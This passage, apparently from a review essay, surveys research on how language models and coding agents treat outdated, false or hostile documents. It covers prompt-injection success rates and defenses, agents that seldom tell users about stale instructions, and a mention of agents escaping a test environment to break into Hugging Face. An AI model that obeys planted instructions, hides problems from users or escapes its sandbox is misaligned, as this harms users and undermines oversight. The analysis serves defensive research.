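A model can also keep its own answer when it should follow the document. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions about scientific papers. They used on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own answers and a larger teacher model guides it at each word. They then edited one fact in each test paper so that the paper supported a different answer, and asked the question again.

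| Measure | Before training | Standard training | Training on paired documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original paper | 49.0% | 52.4% | 51.9% |
| Correct on the edited paper | 44.5% | 39.2% | 42.7% |
| Kept the original answer after the edit | 20.1% | 35.8% | 25.9% |
| Declined to answer after the evidence was gone | 22.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |

The third row counts only questions the model had answered correctly from the original paper. Standard training would have looked like an improvement in a test with only the original papers, although it made the model less responsive to the papers' contents. The increase was about 20 points for the questions on which the untrained model most strongly preferred the original answer, and about 5 points where its preference was weakest.

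Training on paired documents gives the model two versions of each paper that support different answers to the same question, so no memorized answer can be right for both. This recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost on edited papers and kept 85% of the gain on original ones. In another variant, Xu and colleagues showed the teacher the exact passage that settled each question. The small model then scored 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the edited ones, both higher than before training. So training can improve a model's answers without making it less responsive to evidence.

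This experiment can't show whether the model has to become more gullible, because every question was about the paper it was given, so following the paper was always right. Uzunoglu and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of training would make a model follow false documents more often, unless the training also includes cases where the document is wrong.

### How often a source must be wrong before doubt pays

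Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, measured both sides of this trade with Qwen2.5-14B. They warned the model that its documents might be misleading and compared ordinary RAG with a method of their own, which adjusts the model's choice of each word. In simplified form, the probability of choosing the word $v$ is

$$p_{\text{final}}(v) \propto p_{\text{RAG}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{document}}(v)}{p_{\text{memory}}(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

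Here $p_{\text{document}}$ comes from a prompt that tells the model to follow the document, and $p_{\text{memory}}$ comes from a prompt without the document. A positive $\lambda$ moves the answer toward the document, and a negative $\lambda$ moves it toward memory. The method makes $\lambda$ large only when the two sources disagree, and chooses its sign based on the user's instructions and which source gives the more confident prediction. A separate filter replaces the whole answer when memory is much stronger.

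Two of their question sets make a useful example. In TriviaQA the documents are correct, and in ConflictBank they are false. The model finds the two sets about equally hard without documents (65.6% and 61.2%), so they can stand in for a single stream of questions in which a share $w$ of the documents are false:

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-w) \times \text{accuracy with correct documents} + w \times \text{accuracy with false documents}$$

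| Rule | No false documents | 5% false | 30% false | 80% false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the documents | 65.6% | 65.4% | 64.3% | 62.1% | 61.2% |
| Ordinary RAG | 90.2% | 86.3% | 66.7% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Selective trust | 85.6% | 84.1% | 76.5% | 61.4% | 55.4% |

Ordinary RAG, which nearly always trusts the document in this test, works best when fewer than about 10% of the documents are false. Selective trust works best between about 10% and 78%, and ignoring the documents works best above that. A builder whose agent reads good manuals would therefore lose a few points by using selective trust, while a builder whose agent reads the open web would probably gain.

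The result also depends on how much the model knows. Let $m$ be its accuracy without documents, $c$ with correct ones and $f$ with false ones. Ignoring documents beats always trusting them when

$$w > \frac{c-m}{c-f}$$

DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 14.3% of the PyAether scripting tasks without tools and 71.1% with documents. Even if a false manual made every script fail ($f = 0$), the manual would have to be wrong 80% of the time before the model did better without it. Parametric knowledge is little help in deciding whether to doubt an obscure tool's manual, so the agent needs something else to check the manual against.

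This calculation counts all errors equally, although deleting the wrong cell does an engineer more harm than leaving a question unanswered. It also assumes that false documents turn up at random. An attacker chooses which document to falsify, so even a source that is right 99% of the time could be wrong where an error does the most damage.

### Outdated documentation and outdated memory

Most bad documents in engineering are probably outdated rather than malicious. What a model learned in training also goes out of date, and unevenly. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) tested models on writing code for three versions of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. GPT-5.4 got about 70% of tasks right on the first attempt for versions 0.43 and 2.0, but only 27% for version 1.3, where the best model got 51%. A model that does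 well on some versions of a library may therefore do poorly on the one an engineer has installed.

New documentation only partly fixes this. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 older and mostly small models descriptions of 270 recent changes to Python libraries. With a short description of the change, the models adopted the update in about 75% of their code examples, and 43% of those examples ran. With full documentation, 66% ran. Old memory seems to explain only part of the failure, although the paper presents it as a conflict between new documents and old memory. Of the examples that failed to adopt the change, 16% used the old function and 42% simply left out the updated one. Asking models to review their code against the documentation helped.

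The effect of an outdated document depends largely on whether something in the environment contradicts it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied instruction files, which developers write for coding agents and the harness loads at the start of every session. They took three outdated lines from real projects and ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 22 bug repairs, with each line left unchanged, corrected or removed.

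One line gave a command for testing the code, but the tests had since moved to another folder. Agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests, but the harness reported success because the agents had piped the output through another program to shorten it. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the repair tested nothing. Agents still fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, usually after noticing the problem and finding the new folder. Across the whole study, they recovered in 130 of the 133 runs in which they used an outdated path, typically within two tool calls.

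No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, and only 21 of those 133 runs ended with a message telling the user about the outdated line. The mistake didn't persist in the context state, but the outdated line stayed in the project, where it could lead the next agent to repeat the mistake. The tasks asked only for a bug fix, so an agent could reasonably have left the file alone, but it should have mentioned the problem.

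Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested outdated instructions that cause no error. They built 40 Python projects in which an instruction file prescribed one convention, such as printing messages to the screen, while the code used another, such as writing them to a log. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

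Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's general instructions, saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped. This is a simple fix if the file is out of date. But if a team writes a new rule before changing the old code, an agent given this sentence would keep writing code the old way. The sentence changed which source the agents trusted without helping them work out which was right, and the experiment included no projects in which the file was newer than the code.

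Tool output can go out of date within a single run. The EDA-scripting agent gained nothing measurable from feedback that arrived one step late.

### Orders hidden in documents and tool outputs

An agent must read documents and tool outputs, so anyone who can write to them can try to give it orders. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) comes closest to engineering work. It placed hostile text in industrial documents and gave them to models for tasks such as quality inspection, procurement and predicting when machines need maintenance. The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). The rate varied little by task, from 59.0% for customs classification to 70.4% for quality inspection. Attacks meant to falsify the result worked best, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in maintenance.

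Agents can follow hidden instructions and still complete their assigned task. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of agents that read files and use tools, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, as judged by a model. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as a legitimate prerequisite, followed them and then finished the user's task. It completed that task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a test that checked only task completion would have missed most of the damage.

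The newest models do much better in their developers' tests, but the results depend heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat covers Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers later models. Cross (2026) gives the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

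| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
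| Claude Opus 5 | General Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | Not stated | 2.87% |

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figures for ten and a hundred attempts would be 38% and 99%, so some targets seem to resist almost every attack while others fail after a few attempts. The figures for many attempts matter more for an agent on a long task, because an attacker can plant text in many places and the agent reads many of them.

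The same model can also be safe in one setting and weak in another, as Opus 4.6 was in February. A result of zero in 129 scenarios is impressive, but the true rate for similar scenarios could still be about 2%, and the result shows little about other kinds. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

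Comparisons between companies' models are less certain. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another Gray Swan test, which replays 85 recorded agent runs from the point where an attacker could have added text. A model may behave oddly when it has to continue another model's run. Gray Swan also trained its attacking system against Claude models, which could make other models look safer than they are. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in long business tasks. Security vendors have an interest in finding weaknesses, while model developers have the opposite interest.

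### Defenses and what they cost

The main defenses work in different ways, and only some of them help with honest mistakes.

| Defense | Honest mistakes | Attacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for source and version | Help with outdated material | Help if the attacker cannot use a trusted source | Someone must keep the labels accurate |
| Keeping data apart from instructions | Little help, and may favor an outdated instruction | Helps against orders but not against false facts | The agent may ignore useful advice in tool output |
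| Checking a second source or the live tool | Helps | Helps against false facts if the check is independent | Time, and errors that the check cannot expose |
| Limiting permissions outside the model | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Blocks some legitimate work |

A label can record where a passage came from, when it was written and which version of a program it describes. Pufibara guards against honest mistakes this way by tying each simulation result to one version of a Modelica model. Labels are less useful for judging whether a passage is true. *ReliableRAG* (2026) found that methods which discount or exclude documents from less credible sources got much worse as the share of false documents rose. Its own method breaks documents into single factual claims and judges each separately, since a poor source can contain true claims. A credible source can also be incomplete. The official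 PyAether manual, for example, omits the rule that caused the failed deletion.

Keeping data apart from instructions protects more directly against injection. Developers train models to rank instructions from users above text that comes from tools. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) goes further and trains a model to read marked data blocks without following any instructions inside them. But this defense doesn't help against a wrong voltage in a specification, because the wrong value is still data. Xu and Wu think the same ranking explains their result, because the outdated file reached the model as an instruction and the current code reached it only as tool output. Their one-sentence fix fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a clear instruction would probably have changed the agents' behavior even if the explanation were wrong.

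A strict separation could also waste good feedback, such as the repair advice that OpenAI's engineers wrote into error messages. Bousetouane adds that text-level separation is not a complete security boundary, because the model processes trusted and untrusted text through the same mechanism.

The most useful defense for engineering is to check a document against something independent, because this can expose outdated, false and deliberately falsified documents. *READU* (2026) applies this to software documentation. When the code changes, one agent compares the documentation with the code and another compares it with outside facts, such as the current state of a library the project uses. An engineering agent can often run a command in the live program instead, but that takes time and works only if the program reveals the error. Checking also does little against an instruction to copy a file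 elsewhere, because the instruction contains no claim to check. It doesn't help to check a document against a second one that repeats the same mistake, either.

Limits on permissions work even when the model doesn't notice that a document or tool output is unreliable. An agent that can edit only a copy of a layout cannot damage the original, whether it has misread a manual, trusted an outdated script or obeyed an attacker, though its copy may still be wrong. In *Agent harness engineering*, Shaket (2026) argues that permissions, isolation and policy belong in the infrastructure outside the model, and that better models need stronger harnesses of this kind. Shaket cites the agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an incident that also shows that isolation can fail.

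Permission limits can block legitimate work. A defense that blocked every change would stop every harmful one and look perfect in a test that contained only attacks. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, therefore includes changes that an operator has approved. Only 10 of its 130 scenarios involve approved changes, so it gives at most a rough idea of how much legitimate work a defense blocks, but few tests of defenses measure this at all.
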